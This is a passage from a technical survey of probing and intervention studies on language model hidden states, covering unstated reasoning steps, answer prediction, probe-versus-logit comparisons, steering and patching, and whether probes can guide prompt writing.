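| Model | Steps | Original order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% |
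| Mistral 7B, specially trained | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral 7B, specially trained | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B, specially trained | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% |

The order should have little effect on a model that adds up all the numbers at once, but a large effect on one that calculates each value as it reads. In reverse order, the prompt starts with "A=B-1;" and gives the value of E only in the last line. Since no token can attend to later ones, the model can't calculate any of the values until it reaches that line. Qwen's steep fall on the longer problems therefore fits the idea that it had calculated values as it read. Probes on the hidden states at the end of each line could test this directly.

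The specially trained Mistral did produce the intermediate values at the final token. Probes could decode them one after another in successive layers, but each extra step in the problem pushed the calculation into later layers. The second value began to appear at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step ones. In five-step problems, the model reached the last of its 32 layers before it had worked out the final steps. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can work through silently, even when no information is lost. When ordinary models could write out their steps, even one with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly all the problems.

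### Do more steps mean less information?

Whether each step of inference makes information harder to decode depends on what we compare. An experimenter can compare problems that need different numbers of steps, or the different steps of a single problem.

Answers tend to be less decodable when a problem takes more steps. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used games in which a model had to infer its opponent's type. A linear probe for that type became less accurate as the inference took more steps, with the largest drop between one step and two. The accuracy of a nonlinear probe fell in the same way, as did that of the model's own answers when the researchers asked it. This makes it more likely that the model failed to make the inference than that it held the information in a form a linear probe can't read.

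Within a single problem, later steps can be easier to decode than earlier ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) studied questions that chain several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the director of this film?", where the director is the intermediate step. At the last token, the intermediate step was decodable, but the final answer was decodable with higher probability and often from an earlier layer. If the model worked through the chain layer by layer, the intermediate step should become decodable first. In Yu's problems, too, the final answer was easier to decode than the steps before it. This makes sense if the last-token state mainly holds what the model needs for its next token.

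Training and size also affect whether a model's unstated intermediate steps can be decoded. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that had learned to reason in hidden states instead of words. The average probability of the middle value of a short calculation stayed between 0.36 and 0.71 throughout the model's six hidden reasoning steps. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applied a probe to the hidden states of all tokens in logic problems and found that intermediate conclusions were easier to decode in models with more layers. Both results suggest that missing steps depend more on how a model solves a problem and where the experimenter looks for them than on a fixed loss per step.

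In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier idea that harder properties appear in deeper layers. They trained a linear probe for every layer of nine models, on nine sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, emotions and reasoning. Probes for true and false statements about cities became almost perfect in relatively early layers. Probes for StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, did not reliably get above 70% accuracy.

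But the paper sorted the sets into easy and complex partly by how early the probes succeeded, so the link between difficulty and depth is partly circular. The link is less clear when difficulty is measured separately, by how well models answer the questions. When Jin and colleagues prompted three models with the same questions, the models got only 65% right on CommonClaim, a set of general statements, and 94% on film reviews, yet the probes levelled off earlier for CommonClaim. On the two reasoning sets, the probes did best in the middle layers. A probe can level off early because the model has already worked out the property or because later layers don't improve on a poor result, so the layer alone doesn't show how hard a property is.

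### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

The last kind of unstated information concerns the model's own response. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on the hidden states of the prompt to predict six properties of the answer. They used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions.

| Property of the answer | Layers where the probes did best |
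|---|---|
| Length | Middle |
| Number of reasoning steps | Middle |
| Which animal appears in a story | Late |
| Which option the model picks after an explanation | Late |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | Nearly all |
| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | Nearly all |

For the first two properties, the predictions correlated with the real values, most strongly in the chat models. For the other four, the probes beat random guessing. They also worked on a second set of prompts for the same task, though less well. Within each model family, larger models gave better results.

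Dong and colleagues call this planning, but leave open whether the information influences the answer. Its presence is unsurprising because the models always picked the most probable token, so the prompt determined the entire answer. If the last-token state identifies the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved under certain conditions, it also identifies the answer. The probes show that some of this information is easy to extract, but some is also easy to guess from the prompt's wording. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story that opens at a pond is more likely to feature a frog than a camel. Random guessing is too weak a baseline to distinguish a plan from such clues.

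*How Much is Left?* compares answer-length predictions against stricter baselines. Its linear probe uses the last-token state to predict how many tokens the answer will have. The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. The constant guess is the median length for that kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Constant guess | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Count down from a given number to 0 | 150.18 | 5.27 |
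| Count from 0 up to a given number | 150.17 | 29.73 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 58.66 | 42.29 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 57.86 | 44.20 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 204.21 | 117.19 |

The result for counting down is by far the most impressive, but it is the least informative because the prompt states the number, which fixes the length of the answer. The training and test sets also each had one prompt for every number from 0 to 300, so the probe had trained on every test prompt.

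The error was almost six times as large for counting up as for counting down, although the answers are equally long. This is likely because a model that counts down from 237 has to begin its answer with "237", so its last-token state must contain that number. A model that counts up begins with "0" and doesn't need the 237 until later. The two other models in the study show the same difference.

The maths problems are a better test because their prompts don't state the answer's length. A predictor given only the prompt's length and words had an average error of 50.5 tokens. That is half of the probe's 16-token improvement over the constant guess, so simple clues don't explain the other 8 tokens. No predictor could reach zero error, because the model sampled its answers at random and their lengths varied. Even using nine sampled answers to a problem to predict the length of a tenth gave an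 average error of 34.8 tokens, which is fairly close to the probe's 42.3.

Models are much worse at reporting this information. Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of each answer before giving it. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either, but unlike the models, they had trained on thousands of answers with known lengths.

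A probe's estimate of how much a model has left to write can change as the model writes. In *How Much is Left?*, a probe read every token of Qwen3-4B's answers to maths problems. Its estimate rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without the word. The model may have detected a mistake and so had more to write, or the probe may have learned that "Wait" tends to come before long passages. The paper has no control that separates these explanations.

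How early a probe can predict a model's answer depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* probed DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the probe predicted the final choice well above the chance level of 28% before the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, which has much harder science questions, the probe could decode the choice only gradually as the model reasoned. A wrong prediction from a probe at the end of a hard prompt may therefore mean that the model hasn't yet worked out its answer.

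## If a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, what has been explained?

Suppose a model answers the baker prompt with "carry", but a probe reads "measure" from its last-token state. It is tempting to say that the model knew the right answer and didn't give it, as Lu and colleagues did when they found such gaps in long prompts. But that conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

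- A probe can decode "measure" from the hidden state.
- The model's logits lack this information.
- The model answered "carry" because it neglected this information.

When a probe beats its baseline on a model's wrong answers, that is evidence only that the right word can be decoded, often in just a minority of the errors. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that probes identified the right word for an average of 32% of wrong answers, against a baseline of 12.5%. The share ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B and tended to be higher in models that did better at the task.

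### What the logits still contain

A wrong answer shows only that some other word had the highest logit. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the model is often wrong although its logits always reveal the right answer. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state equal Z. The model gives two words the logits

S = (0, Z − 2)

If Z is 0 when "carry" is right and 1 when "measure" is right, the results are:

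| Right word | Logit of "carry" | Logit of "measure" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 0 | −2 | carry |
| measure | 0 | −1 | carry |

The model always answers "carry", so it is wrong whenever "measure" is right. A probe on the hidden state gives the right answer in all of these cases, but this isn't evidence of knowledge hidden from the output, because the logits contain the same information. The logit of "measure" is −1 when that word is right and −2 when it isn't, so adding 1.5 to it would correct every answer.

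The model computes its logits S from the hidden state R, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about Z than the state does. The amount they lack is

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

In the example, both terms on the right are zero because the state and the logits each determine Z. The model's answer never changes, so it leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about Z. Comparing a probe with the answer would therefore suggest that 1 bit was lost, although the logits still contain it.

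Testing whether a real model's logits lack information requires training one decoder on the hidden state and another on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B at an early and a late point in its training. The prompts had six pairs, and their wording differed between training, validation and test. One decoder received the last-token state just before the final readout, and the other received the logits of the 25 candidate words. This restriction matters because the full list of about 50,000 logits is computed from only 2,048 numbers, so one could normally recover those numbers exactly from the full list.

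The table gives results on prompts the model answered wrongly. A positive advantage would mean that the hidden-state decoder had the lower loss.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 232 | 193 |
| Hidden-state decoder right | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Logit decoder right | 2.6% | 18.1% |
| Advantage of the hidden state | −1.81 | −0.01 |
| 95% interval | −2.05 to −1.56 | −0.18 to 0.16 |

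Late in training, the hidden state had no detectable advantage over the logits. This is weak evidence that the logits contain everything the hidden state does, because neither decoder clearly beat the one-in-six baseline. The decoders had only 20 training examples per word and were tested on new wording.

The early result also shows how much training problems can distort the comparison. By the same inequality, the hidden-state decoder's much higher loss must come from difficulty in learning, perhaps because it had to fit 2,048 numbers instead of 25. The same difficulty could hide a real advantage later on. The experiment used only one model and one test wording.

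A simpler check is how the model ranked the right word, which was its second choice in 43 of the 193 late errors (22%). Ranking the six words in the prompt above all others, but in random order, would put the right word second in about 20% of errors, so the ranking alone shows little sign of the binding. In another experiment, six models had to track a variable's value through Python programs. Probes often recovered the right value when the answer was wrong, but they didn't beat the logits in any of the six models.

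### Repairing answers by steering

Ravulapalli and Chadha used steering to test whether the binding can change the answer. At a layer chosen on separate prompts, they added a vector to the last token's hidden state. The vector pointed from the model's wrong word towards a target word and had half the hidden state's norm. They then ran the remaining layers and counted how many errors became correct answers.

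| Model and training step | Errors | Repaired, true word as target | Repaired, probe's word as target | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At the end of training, steering Pythia-1.4B towards the probe's word repaired 64% of the model's errors, compared with 8% for a random direction of the same length, so the direction matters and not just the disturbance. Steering towards the true word repaired 67 more errors than steering towards the probe's word. The difference must come entirely from prompts where the probe chose a wrong word, because the two interventions are identical when the probe is right.

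Steering can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, so counting only the answers it fixes may exaggerate its benefit. At the end of training, steering with a closely related version of the method raised accuracy on all 400 test prompts from 32.3% to 75.3%. At step 8,000, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%.

In their earlier paper, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that steering towards the probe's word raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-14B, which had little room to improve, to 43 in Pythia-1.4B. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the true word repaired only 18% of errors. A failed repair doesn't show that the probe was wrong, because the chosen layer may have little control over the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies on other tasks in which steering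 failed to correct errors that probes had detected.

### Why a repair doesn't reveal the cause

Steering towards the true word can work even if the model doesn't have the information, because the experimenter supplies the answer. At training step 8,000, such steering corrected 80% of Pythia-1.4B's errors. But on a similar set of prompts at the same step, the probe found the right word in only 23% of errors, not far above the one-in-six baseline.

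When the target is the word the probe predicts, the information comes from the model's own hidden state. But the probe extracts it and the experimenter writes it back in a form the later layers can use, so the repair may bypass the step that normally fails. A successful repair shows that the later layers respond to the added direction. The unaltered model might use a different direction, or make little use of the binding at all.

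*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this problem with a tiny network, which we can follow with simple numbers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the network three internal numbers. The first copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third copies the input and normally determines the output. Suppose the output is twice the second number plus the third:

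| Run | Internal numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input −1 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Input 1, with (−1, −1, 0) added | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

A probe that adds the first two numbers identifies the input perfectly, and steering along the same direction changes the output as expected. But steering works by activating the second number, which the network never uses without steering. It doesn't change the third number, which normally determines the output.

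One way to check whether the model normally uses a direction is to replace the whole state as well as the part along that direction. If the model does use it, replacing everything should usually have an effect too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which changing one direction reduced the difference between two logits by 46.7%, while replacing the same component's entire output increased it by 8%. Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful. The size of an intervention also matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many methods produce hidden states unlike those a model produces naturally. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive.

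The model might also make these errors because its later layers become insensitive to the binding. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly the output responds to small changes along the binding's direction. The response was no weaker on wrong answers than on right ones, so insensitivity doesn't explain the errors, but the measurement didn't identify their cause.

### Removing information

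A removal test takes information out of a hidden state and checks whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Remove from the states the directions that the probe uses.
3. Repeat with a new probe until none does noticeably better than always predicting the most common label.
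4. Let BERT predict words from the altered states.

One control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. A second gave the model the property's labels and retrained its final part. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The last two columns give its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
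|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode the start and end of a phrase from BERT's hidden states with accuracy well above the 59% that comes from always predicting the most common label. But removing this information didn't hurt BERT's ability to predict words, whereas removing the part of speech hurt it far more than removing random directions did. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model uses a property. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden states, and removing that many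 directions of any kind destroys most of its ability to predict words.

In these runs, BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, which is closer to how BERT was trained, its accuracy started at about 58%. Removing the directions that encode phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing those for phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries in this layer, and it may also have used them in earlier layers.

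The removal method can take out too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two out of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than the original method did. This didn't happen with two methods that are more precise, one of which removes only the directions along which the average states of the labelled groups differ.

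For the baker prompt, a removal test should include prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model still answered them correctly after the binding's directions were removed, the probe might have been reading a copy that the model doesn't need. Failure to use that copy would then not explain the errors well.

### Copying states between runs

Activation patching, used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues and by Karim and colleagues, copies a hidden state or a component's output from one run into another. Copying a state from the successful run into the failed one tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer. Copying a state from the failed run into the successful one tests whether the right answer depends on the state it replaces.

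Restoring part of a model in a failed run and breaking it in a successful run can give different results. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the answer depends on signals for both "Nobel" and "Peace", which a later neuron combines. Restoring only one signal doesn't repair a failed run, but restoring the neuron does. In a successful run, breaking either signal or the neuron ruins the result. An experimenter who only tried to restore the answer would find the neuron and miss the signals it depends on.

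Even if patching in one state restores the right answer, other states may restore it too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that patching usually shows an average effect over many prompts. To say that a component caused the answer to one prompt, an experimenter has to show that this answer would have been different without that component, and specify what else stays fixed.

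### Reasoning states and direct answers

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) used patching to test Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 school maths problems. The models solved 84.6% and 89.2% of the problems when they wrote out their reasoning, but only 8.7% and 19.8% when they had to answer immediately. The researchers then copied single hidden states from the written reasoning into the final prompt token of the run where the model answered immediately. For at least 99.5% of problems, one or more of these copies led to the right answer, often even when the written reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

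But the experimenters could try nearly 3,000 copies per problem, from about 180 reasoning tokens and half of Llama's 32 layers, and they used the known answer to recognise a success. When they replaced successful copies with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The original states worked better, but this comparison favours them because the experimenters had selected them for having worked.

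The copied state may also have prompted the model to reason, rather than given it the solution. States from the first quarter of Llama's reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those from the last quarter, even though the calculations are further along by then. States taken from verbs and names worked better than those taken from numbers in the calculations, and they more often led the model to write out its reasoning. These patterns are consistent with the model switching from answering immediately to working step by step.

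*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the method to 25 tasks. Its probes for telling successful states from failed ones had an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. For each question, the researchers then built a direction from the averages of the two groups:

direction = average of successful states − 0.5 × average of failed states

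Before the model starts its direct answer, the experimenters rotate its last-token state to point in this direction, without changing its length.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, direction for each question | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, one direction for each task | 46% | 50% |

The directions for individual questions beat written reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens, but the experimenters needed the right answers to build them. On a yes-or-no question, for example, the states that make the model give the right answer count as successful, so their average will tend to point towards that answer, whether it is "yes" or "no". Such a direction can raise accuracy even if the model had no information about which answer was right.

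This would also explain why an average direction for a whole task gave no improvement, since the questions in a task have different answers. Accuracy also didn't improve when the researchers trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt. The objection is weaker for arithmetic, where there are many possible wrong answers and the steered model wrote out short calculations. A useful control would be to build directions towards a chosen wrong answer in the same way. If these worked equally well, the 85% would be little evidence of what the model had worked out.

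### Detecting an error without locating it

A probe might also help explain a wrong answer by showing where the reasoning failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), using difficult maths problems and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each failed attempt from many points and checked how often the model still reached the right answer. Some problems were out of reach from the start. In other attempts, the right answer either remained reachable throughout or became unreachable at a particular step.

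A probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones had an AUC of 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77–0.78 of a classifier that used simple features of the text. In the larger model, the probe wrongly predicted success for 81% of the failed attempts that had passed a point of no return, and for 47% of those that had remained recoverable. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The ranking therefore depended on how the probe was trained, so it can't be taken to show how the model itself represents its mistakes.

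Individual probes did not find the step where an attempt became unrecoverable any better than a rule that used only the attempt's length. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and none of ten trained probes beat the rule. An average of five probes did slightly better than the rule in one of two versions. The hidden states may still contain the step's location, since the labels for it were estimated from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point and contain errors.

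Subhnil and colleagues note that failing to decode something doesn't prove it has no effect. Their example is Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which tested 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals, on six models. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the model's average last-token state on prompts without worked examples from its average on prompts with them, then added the difference to the model's state on new prompts. This steering worked in 10 of the 72 task-model combinations even though the model's own readout could barely find the answer at any layer of the unsteered run. A small neural network could decode the answer in five of those 10 cases, but every decoder failed in the other five.

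These results don't show that the original state already contained the answer. The added direction came from prompts with examples, so it may have specified the task, and the model could then compute the answer in later layers. Consistent with this, when Nadaf applied the readout to the directions themselves, it produced incoherent lists of words, even where steering was over 90% accurate.

### When answers vary, probes often fail

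For stored knowledge, asking a model the same question repeatedly may be a simpler way to tell when to expect a gap between probe and answer. In *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models questions from six sets of dates and locations, such as the year George Washington died, repeating each question about 20 times. They sorted the items by how much the answers varied, divided them into overlapping groups and trained a separate linear probe on each group to predict the true value.

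Probes did worse in groups where the answers varied more. The rank correlations were mostly between −0.7 and −1, where −1 means a perfectly reversed order. The main exception was a set of US locations, where the two largest models answered too consistently for a useful comparison. The result held across different wordings and the usual range of sampling temperatures.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the probe and the model rely on many of the same numbers in the hidden state. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked the numbers by importance to the model's answer. A probe needed about the top 20% for people with consistent answers and 40% for those with variable ones. They think information spread over more numbers is harder for a probe to learn.

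How much a model has learned about a person could explain both results. If its training data contained little about someone, its answers will vary and a probe will find little to decode. In that case, a varying answer usually indicates missing knowledge rather than knowledge the model failed to express. But the correlations describe groups, and because the groups overlap, the trend looks smoother than it would with separate ones. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Wang and colleagues found that probes could work well in models without instruction training even when the answers were disorganised, so variable answers do not always come with weak probes.

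### What it would take to explain one answer

To show that the model answered "carry" because it neglected the baker's binding, an experimenter would need several kinds of evidence about this prompt:

1. The probe finds "measure", continues to do so when the filler changes, and switches to "paint" when the question asks about the clerk. A single correct prediction could be luck.
2. An equally well-trained decoder of the logits does worse. If it does just as well, the information reached the logits, and the remaining question is why "carry" scored higher.
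3. A change to the hidden state within its natural range makes the model answer "measure", while random changes of the same size and changes towards other words don't.
4. Copying a particular component's output from a closely matched successful run repairs the answer, and copying it the other way spoils the successful run.
5. The same component accounts for the failure in the unaltered run, and other explanations, such as competition from a repeated word, don't explain it equally well.

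Ravulapalli and colleagues provide evidence of the first kind for bindings in general, and their random controls provide part of the third kind. But their results are averages over many errors and, as they point out, don't show that the model held the right binding in any individual error.

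## Can probes help people write better prompts?

People could improve their prompts if they knew which of two wordings would work better, or whether a prompt lacked something the model needs, even without a full explanation of every error. A probe could help if rewording a prompt changes what the probe can decode, and those changes predict the quality of the answers.

### Relevant instructions and random words

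Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested whether a relevant instruction makes the property it asks about easier to decode. They wrote five templates for each of four tasks: detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One template put "Is this a toxic comment?" in front of the text. They also tested five strings of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and the text with nothing added, for 26 versions in all. They ran BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on these prompts, averaged the hidden states over the tokens, and trained a linear probe to predict the correct label.

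The table gives the probes' F1 scores for finding toxic comments, using the last layer of each model.

| Added to the comment | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.65 | 61.17 | 60.25 |
| Random words | 61.11 | 61.87 | 59.28 |
| Toxicity instruction | 61.55 | 61.68 | 59.63 |
| Sentiment instruction | 61.57 | 61.24 | 59.64 |
| Topic instruction | 61.09 | 61.50 | 59.84 |

In BERT, the toxicity instructions raised the score by 0.9 points, but so did the sentiment instructions, and random words raised it by half as much. Random words worked best in RoBERTa, and every addition lowered the score in GPT-2. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern either. On film reviews, for instance, sentiment instructions slightly helped BERT and slightly hurt RoBERTa. The tests on whether one sentence follows from another are not very informative, because the probes were close to chance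 with or without an instruction.

In a further experiment, the researchers computed the hidden states of the instruction and the comment separately and then averaged the two. The differences between templates almost disappeared, because the same instruction adds the same numbers to every example, and a linear probe can cancel them out by changing its constant term. The small effects in the table must therefore come from the model reading the instruction and the comment together.

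Relevant instructions may still help, despite these results. The probe learned which property to predict from up to 160,000 labelled comments. A model without such training needs the prompt to specify whether to report the comment's toxicity, sentiment or topic. An instruction could therefore turn a useless answer into a correct one without making any of these properties easier to decode. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy didn't report how well the models themselves answered with each template, so we can't tell from their results whether prompts with higher probe scores also give better answers.

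They also warn that the findings may not carry over to larger models trained to follow instructions. Their three models have at most a few hundred million parameters and were not trained this way. In newer models, a prompt can change the hidden states far more, as Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" message did in Gemma 3 27B. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current models, but the difference between finding a property and being told to report it applies to models of any size.

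### A direction that predicts compliance

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states to predict whether a model's answer would comply with a simple instruction. The direction the probes found also predicted compliance on new tasks, but not with new types of instruction. Shifting hidden states along this direction made models comply more often than random shifts did, without making the answers worse. The direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or the instruction was.

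This suggests a way to choose between "Answer in capital letters" and "Use only capital letters". The writer could run the model on both prompts, score the hidden states with the probe and keep the wording that scores better, all before the model writes anything. Compliance falls steeply when a prompt holds many instructions, so an early warning would be especially useful for long lists. But a long list usually mixes several types of instruction, and the probe may fail on types missing from its training.

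Training the probe also requires answers that someone has checked for compliance. A writer who can check answers could try both wordings and count the compliant answers. The probe saves work only if it stays accurate on many new prompts.

### Letting a probe decide when to ask

Sometimes the best change to a prompt is to add the answer to a question the model should have asked. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should ask a question. A student model solved maths problems, and a teacher model answered its questions without giving away the solution. In most experiments, the same model played both roles.

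1. The student stops partway through its solution and drafts several questions about its latest step.
2. For each question, a small neural network reads the student's hidden states from before and after the question. It predicts how likely the student is to reach the right answer.
3. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the student asks the question with the highest prediction.
4. The teacher replies, and the student rewrites the step.

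For example, if the predictions for three questions are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the student asks the third question because the first prediction is below the threshold. One version of the method checked the probe every five steps. An adaptive version checked it only when a separate reward model, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, had rated a step as weak.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B without its extended thinking mode. Accuracy comes from a majority vote over several attempts, and the average number of tokens is in brackets.

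| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (competition maths) | AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 90.6% (270) | 86.6% (698) | 36.7% (1,271) |
| Probe every five steps | 92.6% (1,374) | 86.0% (4,885) | 28.6% (20,523) |
| Probe at weak steps | 93.1% (296) | 85.6% (1,104) | 30.0% (5,317) |

The adaptive version gained 2.5 points on school maths while using about 10% more tokens. But elsewhere the paper reports 92.7% accuracy without questions, which would leave almost no gain. On the two harder sets, it used more tokens and did slightly worse, though AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference there is about two of them.

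In thinking mode, the adaptive version cut Qwen3-4B's tokens on school maths from 2,327 to 568, and accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1%. But Olmo-3-7B used more tokens with the method, 33,243 per AIME problem compared with 15,429 without it.

The probe and the reward model together were fairly good at finding problems that the student had got wrong. In the adaptive runs without thinking mode, they triggered a question on 539 problems, of which the student had originally got 277 wrong. The share of correct attempts rose by an average of 7.4 points on those 277 problems but fell by 7.4 points on the 262 that the student had originally got right, so the overall gain was only 0.2 points. Some of these changes would happen if the student just tried again, because the share cannot rise on a problem that it had solved in every attempt.

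The questions were often unhelpful. One asked whether the reasoning would still hold if a hall contained 1,001 students instead of 1,000. The researchers sorted the teacher's replies on MATH-500 by keywords and counted no more than 6% as corrections. A teacher that is the same model and sees the same problem also has little to add. A user could supply a missing date or explain an ambiguous word, but Luo and colleagues didn't test prompts that lacked necessary information.

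### Restating the right fact

If a model has the information it needs but uses it poorly, one remedy is to repeat the information. Karim and colleagues tried this in their experiments with competing words, where filler separates a key and its word from the question. They repeated the correct pair after every 128 tokens of filler, so the last copy was never far from the question.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
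|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Competing keys | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First value | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Competing keys | 2,048 | 0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First value | 1,024 | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First value | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |

The first row shows the most striking change, with Qwen going from none of 400 prompts right to 399. In the last row, restating the pair hardly helped. Karim and colleagues explain that Llama no longer answered in the right form. But even among the candidate words, a wrong one had a higher logit than the right one on average, so the form wasn't the only problem.

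The experimenters knew which pair the question would ask about and repeated only that one. For the baker prompt, this would mean writing "baker: measure" repeatedly and leaving out the clerk, the pilot and the guard. A user who knows which line matters can do the same, but a user with a 300-page contract may be asking the model because they don't know where the answer is.

The result also doesn't show that the model began to use information it had been ignoring, since it could have copied the newest statement. The experimenters' code included a control that repeats the wrong word and another that inserts irrelevant text in the same format, but the paper reports neither. If the model answered with the wrong word after it was repeated, we would know that the model follows the newest statement, whatever its hidden states held before.

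Another of their experiments, which used more natural notes and multiple-choice answers, suggests that restating a fact does more than shorten the distance. With no filler, restating the fact raised Gemma-2-9b-it's score from 33% to 100%. With 2,048 tokens of filler, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score only from 43% to 60%.

The probe was also a poor guide to when restating would work. With 512 tokens of filler between competing keys, it did worse on Qwen's wrong-value errors than guessing between the two assigned words, yet restating the pair raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.8% to 99.3%. Restating can help even when a probe can't find the information.

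### Reciting the evidence first

A model can also do the restating itself, so a person doesn't have to pick out the right fact. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, after measuring how much length hurts a model that can still find what it needs. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. The problems covered school maths, multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), and adding up three of 50 listed variables. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure.

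The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with no essays and with 30,000 tokens of them.

| Task | Right answers | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96.0% → 11.0% | 100% → 83.0% |
| School maths | 87.8% → 75.5% | 99.1% → 89.0% |
| MMLU | 63.2% → 39.0% | 97.0% → 97.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 9.7% | 100% → 89.2% |

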